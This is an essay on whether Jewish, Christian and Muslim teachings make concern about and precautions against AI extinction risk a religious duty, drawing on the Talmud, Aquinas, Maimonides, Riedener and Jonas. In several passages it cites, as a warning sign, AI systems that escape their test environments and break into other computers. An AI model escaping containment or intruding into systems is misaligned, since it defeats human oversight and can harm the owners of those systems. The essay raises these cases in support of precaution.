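Suppose a woman with no special influence reads that a senior employee of an AI company puts the chance of human extinction at more than 10 per cent, and she stops sleeping. Jesus's question about whether worrying can add an hour to one's life applies to her, and so does Lewis's advice, which she can follow without thinking the estimate is wrong. Philippians and the Psalms don't oblige her to feel guilty about being awake. In a Talmudic dispute about Proverbs 12:25, one rabbi advises people to push a worry out of their minds and another advises them to tell it to someone else. A well-known song based on a saying of Rabbi Nachman of Breslov calls the world a narrow bridge and says that the main thing is not to fear at all. His own words, in Sefaria's *The Emotions*, a collection of texts on fear, are closer to "do not frighten yourself". She may not be able to stop feeling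 afraid, but she can avoid frightening herself further by not reading forecasts at midnight.

Muslims can follow the Prophet, who in a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection asks God to protect him from worry and grief, and also from incapacity and laziness. The pairing is a useful warning for a believer who follows Jachter's rule and leaves to God whatever she cannot control, because people can sometimes control together what none of them can control alone. A million voters might change a government's policy on AI, but they will not if each decides that the matter is out of their hands.

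An engineer at an AI company is in a different position, because Rashi's kind of fear concerns the results of one's own actions. Suppose he has found a fault in a safety test and sleeps well. His calm may be trust in God, or it may be the confidence of the people of Jerusalem, who thought things would keep going well because they already were. If he says nothing because he is afraid of losing his salary, he has the fear Aquinas condemns, that of lacking what he needs if he does what he ought. Matthew 6, which people usually quote to calm those worried about AI, is then a reason for him to speak, though it does not settle whether he should also resign.

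A legislator is responsible for other people's safety, as Paul was for his churches. An objection in CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to be solicitous about temporal matters?* quotes Romans 12:8, where Paul tells those who rule to do so with solicitude. Aquinas criticizes excessive care of this kind but does not tell rulers to give it up. A legislator could meet this standard by reading the evidence on AI and holding hearings, even without feeling anxious, but anxiety alone would not be enough.

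She also has to avoid Rabbi Zechariah's mistake of letting a small worry about precedent block every response to a large danger. Under Luzzatto's rule, she would start with harms already seen, such as AI systems that escape their test environments and break into other computers. A law requiring companies to contain such systems would also reduce the risk of something much worse, so she could vote for it without first deciding whether extinction is foreseeable.

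## Whether prayer and keeping the commandments are enough

An engineer who finds a fault in a safety test or a legislator with a vote can act directly against the danger from AI. Most believers can't, and some would say they protect humanity best by praying, studying scripture and obeying God. Premise (4) depends on that claim. The rabbis argued about it in unusual detail because the Talmud promises protection to people who keep the commandments (*mitzvot*) but also limits that promise.

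### The case for relying on merit

In tractate Sotah 21a, the rabbis ask what merit could delay the punishment of a guilty woman who undergoes an ordeal in the Temple because her husband suspects her of adultery. In the translation on Hadran's *Sotah 21*, a study page for Talmud learners, Rabbi Menahem bar Yosei compares a commandment to a lamp, which protects for a while, and Torah to daylight, which protects for ever. A man walking at night with a torch can avoid thorns and pits, but only the dawn rids him of wild animals and robbers. Rava then says, in a rule believers still quote, that Torah "protects and saves" people while they study it and goes on protecting them from misfortune when they stop.

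Tractate Ketubot 77b describes how rabbis responded to a contagious disease. Rabbi Zeira would not sit where the wind blew from a patient, and Rabbi Elazar would not enter a patient's tent. But Rabbi Joshua ben Levi risked his life by sitting right up against patients while he studied, reasoning that Torah must surely protect the people to whom it gives grace.

In Pesachim 8b, Rabbi Elazar teaches that people come to no harm on their way to or from performing a commandment. Another rabbi says that when farmers leave for a festival in Jerusalem, their cows graze safely and no marten touches their poultry. When students who had to walk to Rav's school in the dark asked him about robbers, he told them to come and took responsibility for their safety.

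Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, extends the promise to a whole people. Leviticus 26 offers Israel rain, plenty and peace if it keeps the commandments. In his comment on verse 11, translated in hebrewbible.app's *Commentary for Leviticus 26:11*, he says that when Israel is perfect and numerous, nature does not govern its affairs at all. God removes sickness, so nobody needs a doctor. In the age of prophecy, righteous people who fell ill consulted prophets, and 2 Chronicles blames King Asa for turning to physicians. Nachmanides adds that once people became used to medicine, God left them to natural accidents. A defender of premise (4) could say the same about technical safeguards and add that a promise to a nation suits a danger to everyone better than a promise to one traveller.

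The Musar movement, which taught moral self-discipline in Lithuanian yeshivas from the nineteenth century, offers a different argument. Rabbi Yosef Yozel Horowitz, who founded the Novardok yeshivas, taught that someone who trusts God completely can do without ordinary effort. In a well-known story, his only candle goes out while he is living alone in a forest, and a stranger knocks and hands him another. Rabbi Eliyahu Dessler (d. 1953) thought most people still owe such effort, which Jews call *hishtadlut*, but denied that it causes anything. Following Luzzatto, he saw effort as a tax that people have owed since God told Adam he would eat bread by the sweat of his brow, and he held that doing more than they owe gains them nothing.

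Believers with no political influence have a serious case for relying on prayer and the commandments. One voter can hardly affect AI policy at home and cannot affect it abroad. Yet Maimonides, in *Laws of Repentance* 3:4, tells each person to imagine the whole world balanced exactly between merit and guilt, so that a single good deed could save it. In Genesis, God agrees to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people. Christians read in James 5:16 that a righteous person's prayer has great power, and Muslims read in Qur'an 8:33 that God would not punish people while they were asking forgiveness. Someone who accepts these teachings and has one spare hour can reasonably conclude that reciting psalms will do more good than writing to a legislator.

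### Where danger is common

Rabbi Elazar's promise that no harm comes to people performing a commandment comes up in Pesachim because it seems to conflict with a ruling. Before Passover, Jews search their homes for leavened bread, but they need not search every hole in a wall they share with a neighbour who might suspect sorcery and turn on them. The rabbis answer that the case is different where harm is common. They cite the prophet Samuel, whom God sends to anoint a new king while Saul is still on the throne. When Samuel says that Saul will kill him, God tells him to take a calf and say that he has come to offer a sacrifice, rather than telling him to have more faith.

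In My Jewish Learning's *Yoma 11*, the rabbis apply the same exception to a man who was checking *mezuzot*, the parchments on Jewish doorposts, when a Roman official fined him a thousand zuz, about three years' wages for a labourer. Rav was unsure whether his students were safe going home. According to *shluchei mitzvah ainan nizokin* (2024), a blog post on the passage, the return journey is protected only when the commandment is complete, and a student may be leaving early because he is tired of his study partner.

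A defender might reply that AGI is not a common danger, since nobody has encountered one. Nefesh's *Jewish Life Insurance*, a short psychological commentary on the page, even suggests why merit might work especially well against it. Perhaps merit makes the snake leave the wall before anyone searches there, but does not stop a snake already poised to bite. Merit would then be most useful against dangers that do not exist yet. But Samuel's case counts against this, because Saul had not killed any prophets when Samuel refused to rely on his own mission. Samuel judged the danger from Saul's power and motives, as people who warn about AI judge it from what such systems could do. Whether their judgement is sound depends on the evidence, not on the merit of the person judging.

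The Talmud also forbids relying on miracles in general. Tractate Ta'anit 20b warns people not to stand in a dangerous place expecting a miracle, because it may not happen, and if it does, it uses up their merit. Rav Huna once had wine in a house that was about to fall down. He led the pious Rav Adda inside and kept him talking while servants carried out the wine, and the house collapsed as soon as they left. Rav Adda's merit had apparently kept the house standing, and he was annoyed that Rav Huna had used it that way.

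The next page of the tractate tells of a plague in the town of Sura that spared Rav's neighbourhood. People credited Rav's merit, but learned in a dream that they had been spared because of a man who lent out his shovel and spade for burials. The story supports the claim that an ordinary believer's merit can protect others, but it also makes merit harder to separate from practical help, because the man's merit came from lending his tools. Sotah 21b describes the opposite, a "foolish pietist" who lets a woman drown because he thinks it improper to look at her.

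### Doctors and bread

Nachmanides, a physician, ends his comment on Leviticus less radically than he begins it. He says that a doctor must not turn a patient away on the grounds that God alone heals. Anyone who injures another person must pay for the treatment, because the Torah does not base its laws on miracles.

In *Ramban on Doctors*, a talk on Nachmanides (Ramban), Rabbi Mayer Twersky says the ideal of living without doctors applied only in the age of prophecy, when a sick person could get God's prescription from a prophet. Nachmanides does praise Rav Yosef, a rabbi who lived after that age and called no bloodletter for twenty-two years, but Twersky replies that bloodletting was preventive medicine and that Rav Yosef was not ill. Twersky also points out that Nachmanides quotes the ruling that anyone who delays saving a life to ask a rabbi's permission sheds blood. He says the same is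 true of someone who sees a person having a heart attack and picks up a book of Psalms instead of calling an ambulance.

This reading leaves the defender of premise (4) one reply. Precautions against AGI are preventive too, so perhaps a person as righteous as Rav Yosef could do without them. But Rav Yosef gave up a treatment for his own body, while precautions against AGI also protect other people. Martin Buber retells a saying of the Hasidic rabbi Moshe Leib of Sassov that even the denial of God has a use. If someone asks you for help, you should not tell him to trust God, but should act as if there were no God and nobody else could help him.

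Maimonides compared medicine to bread and rejected the idea that medicine ever competes with trust. The rabbis praised King Hezekiah for hiding a Book of Cures, and Rashi explains that the sick had been recovering too quickly to humble their hearts. According to The Jerusalem Post, Maimonides thought Hezekiah hid the book because it contained quackery that endangered lives. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Human Initiative and the Divine Hand* explains that the Hazon Ish objected to the comparison with bread because the Talmud cites a verse to permit healing but needs none to permit eating, so healing must raise a religious question that eating does not. Maimonides could answer that the verse settles the question.

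Maimonides regarded healing as a duty, not merely as something God permits. *Maimonides’ Appreciation for Medicine* (Gesundheit, 2011) shows that he derived this duty from the law of returning lost property in Deuteronomy 22:2. By this reasoning, anyone who sees another person in danger must use their own body, money or knowledge to save that person. Knowledge of how an AI system fails would presumably count.

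### Moses at the sea and Jacob before Esau

When Pharaoh's army traps the Israelites at the Red Sea, Moses tells them that God will fight for them and they need only be still. In the next verse, Exodus 14:15, God asks Moses why he is crying out to him and orders the people to go forward. In the Talmud (Sotah 37a), God complains that his loved ones are drowning while Moses prolongs his prayer. God does nearly all the work by dividing the sea, but the Israelites have to walk through it.

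The rabbis also ruled that someone who sees a violent man or a carriage approaching during prayer should shorten the prayer and get out of the way. In discussing the duty to protect oneself, Sefaria's *Noam Beit Midrash* includes a story about a pious man who would not interrupt his prayer to return an officer's greeting. The officer told him afterwards that he had endangered himself, quoting the Torah's command to "guard yourself diligently". In the full story, the man explains that he was standing before a greater king, and the officer lets him go. The Talmud therefore doesn't simply condemn him, though another officer might not have let him go.

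Jacob had a better reason for confidence than most believers, because God told him to go home and promised to be with him (Genesis 31:3). He was still terrified of Esau, and he relied on gifts and preparations for war as well as prayer. According to Berakhot 4a, he feared that he had forfeited the promise by sinning. Even someone who thinks God has promised to preserve humanity might learn from this not to count on the promise.

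In his VINnews article, Rabbi Yair Hoffman matches each of Jacob's preparations to a response to AI. Prayer becomes moral grounding, the gifts become international cooperation, and the preparations for war become audits, safety rules and plans for containing dangerous systems. One reader commented that he was not afraid of AI because it does not run the world. Another objected that Jacob faced an approaching enemy, whereas AI is a tool with no intentions. The second reader has a point, since gifts cannot appease an AI system, but the cooperation Hoffman has in mind is between people, and containing a dangerous system would be sensible whether or not it had intentions.

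Dunner (2025), in *Wrestling with the Future*, draws instead on the night before Jacob meets Esau, when Jacob wrestles with a stranger until dawn and leaves with a limp and a blessing. Dunner, also a rabbi, concludes that humanity always prevails. Our survival so far is poor evidence for this, because if humanity had died out, no one would be here to look back on its record. Despite his confidence, Dunner wants researchers to align AI with human values and make its decisions easier to understand.

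### Testing God

Deuteronomy 6:16 forbids the Israelites to test God as they did at Massah, where they ran short of water and demanded to know whether he was among them. In Matthew 4 the devil sets Jesus on the highest point of the Temple and invites him to jump, quoting the promise in Psalm 91 that angels will guard him. Jesus accepts the psalm as scripture but refuses to jump, and answers with the verse from Deuteronomy.

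Aquinas explains in question 97 of the second part of the second part of the *Summa* what makes an act a test of God. A man who gallops his horse to escape enemies is not testing it, but a man who gallops it for no purpose seems to be trying out its speed. Similarly, people can test God without intending to, by doing something that has no use except to show what God will do. Someone who relies on God alone out of necessity does not test him. Aquinas quotes King Jehoshaphat, who did not know what to do against an invading army and turned his eyes to God. He also quotes Augustine, who says that Paul fled from danger because staying when he could escape would have been testing God.

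By this standard, a woman who has no means of affecting AI does not test God if she only prays about it. A company that released a system it could not control, trusting God to keep it harmless, would be testing him. Most congregations fall between these cases because they have a little influence and could find out how to use it.

The rabbis recognised one exception to the ban on testing God. In Malachi 3:10 God invites Israel to bring tithes and see whether he sends a blessing, and in Ta'anit 9a Rabbi Hoshaya allows testing only in this case. A believer may therefore give to charity and watch for the result, but may not pray or study to test whether God will keep them safe.

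### Public fasts

Maimonides opens his *Laws of Fasts* with a commandment to cry out and sound trumpets over every trouble that comes upon the community, such as famine, plague or locusts. The purpose is repentance. In the Sichos in English translation, people who realise that their conduct brought on the difficulty will cause its removal. In 1:3 he says it is cruel to call the trouble natural and a matter of chance, because this attitude keeps people attached to their bad deeds and so leads to further troubles.

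Maimonides' ruling prescribes prayer and repentance, but it supports premise (4) less than it might seem to, because a community cannot cry out over a trouble that it refuses to take seriously. Its members have to admit that the danger is real and interrupt their week because of it. On Maimonides' view, the reader who was not afraid of AI because it does not run the world was right about who governs, but that would not excuse him from the fast. People can also call a trouble more than chance without denying its natural causes, and Maimonides himself spent his last years treating patients until he was too tired to speak.

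A fast over AGI might not be too early, even though AGI has not yet arrived, because Ta'anit 21b records two fasts that rabbis declared over warning signs. Samuel declared one over a plague in a distant region, and when people objected that it was far away, he asked what river crossing would stop it. Rav Judah declared another when a plague was killing pigs, whose intestines resemble those of human beings. Rabbis today could reasonably disagree about whether AI models that escape their test environments are a similar sign.

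A fast also involves practical work. According to 1:6, people may sound the trumpet on the Sabbath only to gather others to help and rescue. On a fast day, 1:17 requires the court and the elders to sit in the synagogue until noon, examining the townspeople's conduct and restraining the violent and the powerful. A congregation that fasted over AI in this way would spend part of the morning asking what its own members were building or paying for.

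### One free evening a week

Suppose a congregation of fifty adults has one free evening a week and wants to use it against the danger from AI. Two hours each comes to 5,200 hours a year, about the working time of two or three full-time employees. How they should divide that time between prayer and practical work depends on how they think the two are related.

In Nachmanides' ideal society, prayer replaces effort, but the ideal requires a whole people to be righteous in the rest of their lives too. Believers who think their own prayer replaces effort should therefore consider how they and their society behave. A group that prays but cheats its customers does not meet this condition, and neither does an honest group in a country where everyone else cheats.

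Believers might think that prayer works through effort. Aquinas taught that people pray to obtain what God has decided to give through their prayers, so a prayer for safety may lead to a safety measure. Nehemiah, rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem under threat, says that the people prayed to God and posted a guard. Muhammad arranged his troops at the battle of Badr and then prayed so intensely that his cloak slipped from his shoulders. Chris Goswami, in Premier Christianity, likewise calls for AI regulation and sustained pressure for an international agreement, and asks Christians to pray for wisdom among developers and restraint among political leaders. Because these prayers are about what other people will do, it would be odd to make them and never write to those people.

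Or believers might think, with Dessler, that they owe an effort while God alone decides the outcome. On this view effort has no results of its own, so they cannot use its likely results to decide how much to do. Dessler cites Rabbi Zundel of Salant, who bought a lottery ticket as his effort to earn a living, since God needs no more than that to make a man rich. The equivalent for AI might be sending one form letter a year. But a lottery ticket is enough only because the buyer is risking his own income. When a life is at stake, Jewish law expects a rescuer to do what is needed, and the patient in *Miracles Doctors* follows the doctor's instructions carefully while denying that the doctor heals. People who hold Dessler's view should therefore work about as hard against a danger to life as people who think the work causes the rescue, though they will probably blame themselves less if it fails.

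| View | What the congregation does with the evening | How much practical effort is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Prayer replaces effort | Prays and studies for two hours | None, if the whole community is righteous |
| Prayer works through effort | Finds out what would help and does it, then prays for the people who will decide | As much as does some good |
| Effort is owed, but prayer decides | Does what a responsible group would do, then prays | As much as the law requires, whatever the result |

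The middle row does not always require work on AI. If nobody in the congregation understands AI and no decision is pending, the members may do more good by running a food bank and praying about AI. The other danger is that they pick whatever practical task is easiest, or decide too quickly that there is nothing practical to do.

### When some pray and others act

The members might prefer to pray for the full two hours and leave the practical work to people who are better at it. All three religions allow this. In Exodus 17 Joshua fights the Amalekites while Moses stands on a hill with his hands raised. In Acts 6 the apostles appoint seven men to distribute food so that they themselves can concentrate on prayer and preaching. Qur'an 9:122 says that the believers should not all march out to battle, and some from each group should stay and study their religion.

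The rabbis gave legal force to the idea that religious study protects people. Bava Batra 7b–8a exempts scholars from paying for the town's defences because their study guards them, and Maimonides included the exemption in his code. Leaders of Israel's strictly Orthodox Jews make a similar argument against conscripting yeshiva students, saying that their study protects the country.

But a town that exempts its scholars from paying for the wall still needs other people to pay for it. In Sanhedrin 49a, Rabbi Abba bar Kahana says that David could not have studied Torah without his general Joab, and that Joab could not have fought without David. A congregation that relies on this division of labour therefore needs enough people to do the other half, and should know who they are. In Sotah 21, Shevna made a fortune in business while his brother Hillel studied in poverty, then offered Hillel half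 his money for half of Hillel's reward. A heavenly voice rejected the offer. The Talmud contrasts Shevna with men who supported a scholar during his studies. By analogy, a congregation that wants a share in work on AI safety would have to help the people doing it now, perhaps with money, instead of claiming a share after they succeed.

Few people can live by prayer and study alone. In Berakhot 35b, Rabbi Ishmael thought that people should combine study with earning a living. Rabbi Simeon ben Yohai objected that if people plough and sow in their seasons, they will have no time for Torah. He expected others to do the work when Israel does God's will. Abaye said that many who followed Rabbi Ishmael had succeeded and many who followed Rabbi Simeon had failed. Rava told his students to stay away from his school during the two months when the farms most needed them.

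Rabbi David ibn Zimra, a sixteenth-century authority in Egypt, ruled that scholars who had asked for guards could not then claim the scholars' exemption from paying for them. By asking, they had admitted that their study did not protect them enough. A congregation frightened enough of AI to hold a weekly prayer meeting about it would be in a similar position.

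## The argument that concern and precaution are religious duties

The scholars who asked for guards had conceded that somebody needed to keep watch. According to the argument from duty, God commands believers to see that somebody does. The short form of the argument (D1–D3) runs two claims about that command together and assumes that people can do something about AI. In full it has four premises:

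(P1) God commands believers to guard human life.

(P2) The command covers dangers that may never come about.

(P3) AI poses a credible danger of human extinction.

(P4) People can do something to reduce the danger.

(P5) So believers owe it both concern and action.

Scripture and religious law bear mainly on (P1) and (P2). (P3) depends on evidence about machines and the people who make them, although the rabbis had rules for cases where experts disagree.

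### Parapets, watchmen and harm

In Deuteronomy 22:8, God commands builders to put a parapet on the roof so that they do not bring blood on their houses. Maimonides writes in chapter 11 of his *Laws of the Murderer* that the parapet must be ten handbreadths high, roughly up to the waist, and strong enough to lean on. He extends the duty to anything that could kill, so the owner of a well must wall it or cover it. Leaving a known hazard in place breaks a commandment even if nobody has been hurt. A person who says that he will endanger himself and that it is nobody else's business is liable to a beating.

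The Hebrew verse requiring a parapet refers to the victim as "the faller" before he has fallen. In tractate Shabbat 32a, the school of Rabbi Ishmael explains that he was due to fall ever since the six days of creation. An owner who built no parapet is still to blame, because God brings about harm through guilty people. These rabbis accepted a very strong version of premise (1), that God governs everything, and still required the parapet.

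In Ezekiel 33, God says that when he himself brings the sword against a land, he will hold the watchman responsible for the deaths if the watchman sees it coming and does not blow the trumpet. People who hear the trumpet and ignore it are responsible for their own deaths. The townspeople appointed this watchman, so the passage supports a duty to warn for people with a particular post or particular knowledge more than a duty for everyone.

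Muslim jurists start from a hadith in which the Prophet forbids both causing harm and returning it. The Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, includes maxims drawn from this tradition, among them that people should repel harm as far as possible and that averting harm comes before obtaining benefits. Jurists generally applied the second maxim where the harm was at least as great as the benefit, so using it against artificial general intelligence still requires comparing the technology's possible harms with the benefits its makers claim.

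### Danger that may never come

The Mishnah in tractate Yoma rules that if a building collapses on the Sabbath, people must dig through the rubble even if they don't know whether anyone is under it, or whether a person there would still be alive. In the Talmud (85a–b), several rabbis offer proofs that saving life overrides the Sabbath. Samuel cites Leviticus 18:5, where God says that people shall live by his commandments, and adds, "and not die by them." Rava prefers this proof because it also covers uncertain danger, while the others cover only certain danger.

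The example of the diggers also supports (P4), since they do not know that digging will help. They must keep digging even if they find someone so badly crushed that he can live only a short while.

Under Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, a sick person must eat on the Day of Atonement if two doctors say he needs to, even if a hundred disagree. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction from AI, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Karo's rule would favor heeding the warning. However, a patient who eats unnecessarily loses only a fast, while unnecessary restrictions on AI might delay medicines and lead to deaths. The rabbis ranked possibly saving a life above keeping a commandment, which does not show how to choose when lives are at risk either way.

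The duty can also cover indirect dangers. If raiders approach a Jewish town to steal property, Eruvin 45a forbids the townspeople to take up arms on the Sabbath. If the town lies near the border, they must fight even when the raiders want only straw and hay. Rashi explains that the enemy might capture the town and find the rest of the country easier to conquer. Similarly, an AI model that escapes its test environment may do little harm, but its escape may show that a later model could do more.

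Some rabbis limited when saving a life can override other commandments. In the eighteenth century Ezekiel Landau of Prague answered a question from London about whether doctors could dissect a body to learn how to treat the same illness in others. He allowed it only if a patient with that illness was already at hand. Otherwise, he argued, people could grind medicines every Sabbath in case somebody fell ill. The Hazon Ish later asked instead whether the danger was already present in the community, as in an epidemic or a siege. Landau would probably not have let anyone break the Sabbath to prevent extinction from AGI. But testing an AI system does not normally require breaking the Sabbath, and Maimonides requires a well owner to build a wall before any particular person is in danger. A believer can therefore owe ordinary precautions against a danger that would not suspend other commandments.

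### Riedener's three arguments

Jewish law treats extinction as a very large loss of life. Riedener uses Aquinas to argue that it would be a further kind of wrong, beyond killing the people alive at the time.

The first consideration is natural law, which for Aquinas is the part of God's plan that people can recognise from the inclinations he gave them. One inclination, which human beings share with other animals, is to have and raise offspring. No individual has to act on it, and Aquinas approved of celibacy for the sake of contemplation, but the "multitude" has a duty to continue the species. If humanity drove itself to extinction, it would collectively have failed in that duty. Riedener calls the failure total because it would also end every other earthly human good and nobody could ever put it right.

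Riedener next turns to pride, which Aquinas thought the gravest sin and defined as aiming higher than God has appointed. If a technology that people could not control killed them all, they would have overestimated their mastery of it. They would also have made a decision about life and death, which Aquinas reserves for God, and perhaps prevented quadrillions of future lives. Riedener assumes that actively preventing people from existing usurps God's authority much as killing does. That assumption is doubtful, and Riedener himself suggests ways for a Thomist to accept contraception. The argument does not need it, because an engineer who releases a machine he cannot control has overestimated himself whether or not preventing future lives is wrong.

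The third consideration is humanity's place in creation. Aquinas held that, apart from angels, only human beings can know the truth about God, and that this makes them his image. A utilitarian, who judges a world by the happiness in it, sees a difference of degree between a world of flourishing societies and a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, but for Aquinas the second world lacks the most valuable kind of thing in the first. A Christian might reply that the dead will rise, so the image would not disappear for ever. Riedener mentions the idea that human beings will always live on in some form but does not pursue it. This reply weakens the third argument considerably but does not affect the charge of pride.

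Riedener thinks modern Christians can accept these arguments without accepting what Aquinas concluded about sex, animals or the death penalty. They can also accept one of the three arguments without the others.

His restriction to cases where nothing replaces us fits AGI poorly, since a machine that killed everyone might keep running afterwards. Riedener asks whether a universe with a more perfect form of reason might be more valuable than the present one. Aquinas would probably have denied that a machine could have reason, because he thought the intellect belongs to an immaterial soul that God creates. On that view, a world with only machines would have lost God's image as completely as the lizard's world. The argument from pride would also still apply.

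Riedener limits his argument to extinction that people cause. This limit matters less here, because people are building AI, but it sets his case apart from the rabbis'. Their duty to dig people out of the rubble holds whether a careless builder or an earthquake brought the house down. Riedener thinks that letting an asteroid wipe out humanity might be less grave than wiping ourselves out, though still a large moral failure, and that it would be proud to presume no such thing could happen.

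### Due care

People who build AI do not intend to kill everyone, but Riedener argues that good intentions do not give people a general permission to cause harm. He credits Aquinas with the doctrine of double effect, on which a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but does not intend, such as the death of an attacker in self-defence. Riedener points out that a professor still may not race over a pedestrian crossing because she wants to be on time for a faculty meeting. Aquinas says that someone who kills by accident, without having taken "due care", is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide.

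The doctrine also requires that the good be in proportion to the harm and that there be no less harmful way to obtain it. Riedener argues that safety research and international agreements would reduce the risk while taking away little of the benefit, so going without them is wrong. This is convincing for safety tests that delay a product by a few months. It is less convincing for a twenty-year halt, because a Thomist would have to weigh the danger against the real benefits that the halt would postpone.

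Riedener concludes that avoiding extinction is a negative duty, like the duty not to kill, rather than a duty of charity. Aquinas allows people to show more love to those close to them, but nobody may kill a stranger just because he is a stranger. It is also as wrong to do something that will kill a person in a thousand years as something that will kill a person next month. Charity elsewhere cannot discharge the duty, just as a surgeon who operates drunk does not make up for it by giving to famine relief.

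This last step works for people who might cause extinction, but not for everyone else. A nurse who has nothing to do with AI is not endangering anyone. If she gives money to safety research, she is protecting people from what others may do, which is normally charity and competes with her other giving. Riedener avoids this problem by explicitly asking only what humanity as a whole must do. Yet he goes on to say that Christians have strong reasons to give money to reduce the risk of extinction, even if ordinary charity receives considerably less. That conclusion requires an account of how humanity's duty divides among its members, because the fact that some people endanger others does not by itself oblige everyone else to pay for protection.

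Even people who build AI must weigh competing considerations when deciding how much care they owe. An ambulance driver, for example, may cross a junction at a speed that would be reckless for the professor. Riedener is right that nobody may make up for carelessness by donating, but how much care someone owes depends partly on what would be lost by taking it, including what the poor would lose. Wohlever Sánchez argues that God's control of the world gives no more reason to neglect extinction than to neglect poverty, but reaches a better conclusion for the nurse by leaving open which of the two causes Christians should give to.

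### How small a risk still binds

Roofs, roads and medicines all carry some risk to life, so believers need to know when a risk is too small to create a duty. Aquinas thought that bad consequences do not make an action worse if they follow from it only by accident and seldom. Riedener rejects this, because someone who throws stones off a cliff acts wrongly even if the stones kill a passer-by in only 5 per cent of cases. He suggests that Thomists should now think in terms of expected value, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

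Expected value can explain why the stone-thrower does wrong, but it creates a new difficulty. Riedener imagines a future of 100 million billion good lives and notes that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a billion lives. By that measure, we would have a duty to reduce almost any risk of extinction, however small. Riedener offers Christians an alternative to this utilitarian reasoning, and a Thomist who uses expected value to condemn the stone-thrower has to explain why it should not decide every other moral question too.

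Other jurists used rougher distinctions. Al-Shatibi, a Muslim scholar in fourteenth-century Granada, held that a man may not dig a well behind a house door in the dark, where anyone who comes in is bound to fall. He may dig one where people hardly ever fall, because no benefit in this world is entirely free of harm. Jacob Ettlinger, a nineteenth-century German rabbi, asked why Jews may go to sea when the Talmud requires people to thank God for surviving a voyage. He answered that when the danger lies in the future, one may go by what happens in most cases. If that rule applied to AGI, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be acceptable, since humanity would survive in most cases.

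But Ettlinger's traveller risks his own life for his own purposes. The rabbis were stricter about protecting somebody else. They allowed people to break the Sabbath to help a woman in childbirth, though Vidal of Tolosa wrote in the fourteenth century that not one such woman in a thousand dies. Because the risk was so low, he thought helpers should do the work in an unusual way if they could, but he still allowed it. Believers who put the risk of extinction from AI at one in 140 are estimating a risk well above his figure.

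The duty to take precautions also has a lower limit. According to the Mishnah, nobody need worry before Passover that a weasel has carried leavened bread into a room already searched, because then one would also have to worry about weasels going from courtyard to courtyard and town to town, without end. The worry that AI could conceivably kill everyone is similar if nothing more supports it. A failed safety test, or a model that has already broken out of its enclosure, is evidence of danger, more like finding crumbs on the floor.

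### "God guards the simple"

The rabbis also allowed some risks because the public had accepted them. In Shabbat 129b they advise against bloodletting on Tuesdays, when the planet Mars was thought to make certain hours dangerous. Fridays were thought to carry the same danger, but the Talmud allows bloodletting then because many people already did it, citing Psalm 116:6, "The Lord guards the simple."

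In the 1960s Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, relied on this principle when he declined to rule that Jewish law forbids smoking. He advised people not to start but noted that many people smoked, including great scholars. Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg in Jerusalem later forbade smoking because the medical evidence had become too strong.

A defender of premise (5) could say that the public has accepted AI in the same way, since so many people use it. But a student who asks a chatbot to check an essay has not agreed to a chance of extinction. More importantly, people who smoke or have their blood let mainly endanger themselves. Feinstein himself forbade smoking in study halls where it bothered other people. Extinction from AGI would also kill people who have never used a computer, and nobody can accept that risk for them just by using AI.

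Governments sometimes accept risks for a whole population. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and few religious authorities call for a ban on cars. But a parliament that permits cars answers to many of the people who may die on its roads, while no parliament answers to everyone AGI might kill. The verse also refers to simple people, which excludes an engineer who has read the results of his own safety tests.

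The principle is more plausible as a defence of ordinary users. An office worker who uses an AI system to write letters adds very little to the danger and is doing something very common, so the rabbis would probably not have forbidden it.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher, thought that we should not decide by probability when humanity itself is at stake. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he gives "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that he does so because the effects of modern technology reach further than we can predict and what we may lose is immense. Jonas bases this rule on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

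Jonas also thought that people have a duty to learn fear. People naturally fear a violent death, but they don't naturally fear for those who will live centuries from now. He wanted his readers to imagine what might happen to those people until the thought moved them. This fear resembles concern more than anxiety, since its purpose is to guide action. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he adds that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it is unjust to mock the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. The same defence applies to Jonah, whose prophecy of doom was not fulfilled because God spared Nineveh.

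Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, distinguishes Jonas's rule from the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more. Jonas did not expect the uncertainty to go away, and he thought the mere possibility of the worst outcome was enough to justify precaution.

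If the mere possibility of doom is enough to forbid an action, Jonas's rule can forbid both building AGI and giving it up. AGI might kill everyone, but a world without it might lack the means to stop a pandemic that kills everyone. Jonas set probabilities aside, and without them his rule gives no way to choose between the two. The rule is easier to defend as a ban on risking humanity's existence to make life better. Many of the arguments for building AGI are that it would bring wealth, knowledge and cures for disease, and the rule still counts against those.

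Jonas offered his imperative as an axiom. Bertrand thinks he needed a rational metaphysics to support it and failed to provide one, since religious ideas keep entering his account of nature. A believer has less difficulty, because in Genesis 1 God blesses human beings and tells them to fill the earth. But believers should be wary of Jonas's politics. He considered whether a benign tyranny and a noble lie might be needed to prevent an ecological disaster, and some critics call him an authoritarian. Dinneen reads these suggestions as warnings, meant to make people change before anyone forces them to. A government that claimed to be preventing doom on God's orders would be especially hard to contradict.

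### How much control to give up

Jonas asks people to take control of technology before they lose control of it. Dominic Roser, who edited *Effective Altruism and Religion* with Riedener and Huppenbauer, argues that Christian faith also requires giving up some control. God tells Gideon to fight with 300 men when 32,000 are available. In Mark 4, a man scatters seed, and it grows while he sleeps, though he does not know how. Roser suggests that God may ask for surrender because he sees further than we do, or to teach trust and humility. He adds that some decisions may belong to God alone, perhaps including the lifespan of humanity. He leaves this last example out of the shorter *Control or surrender*.

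Roser considers the compromise of acting as if everything depended on us while inwardly leaving the result to God. He thinks this eases the tension but does not remove it, because trust that never changed how people act would not be serious. He also warns against exaggerating the tension, since people who don't plan their good deeds carefully are usually being thoughtless rather than trusting God.

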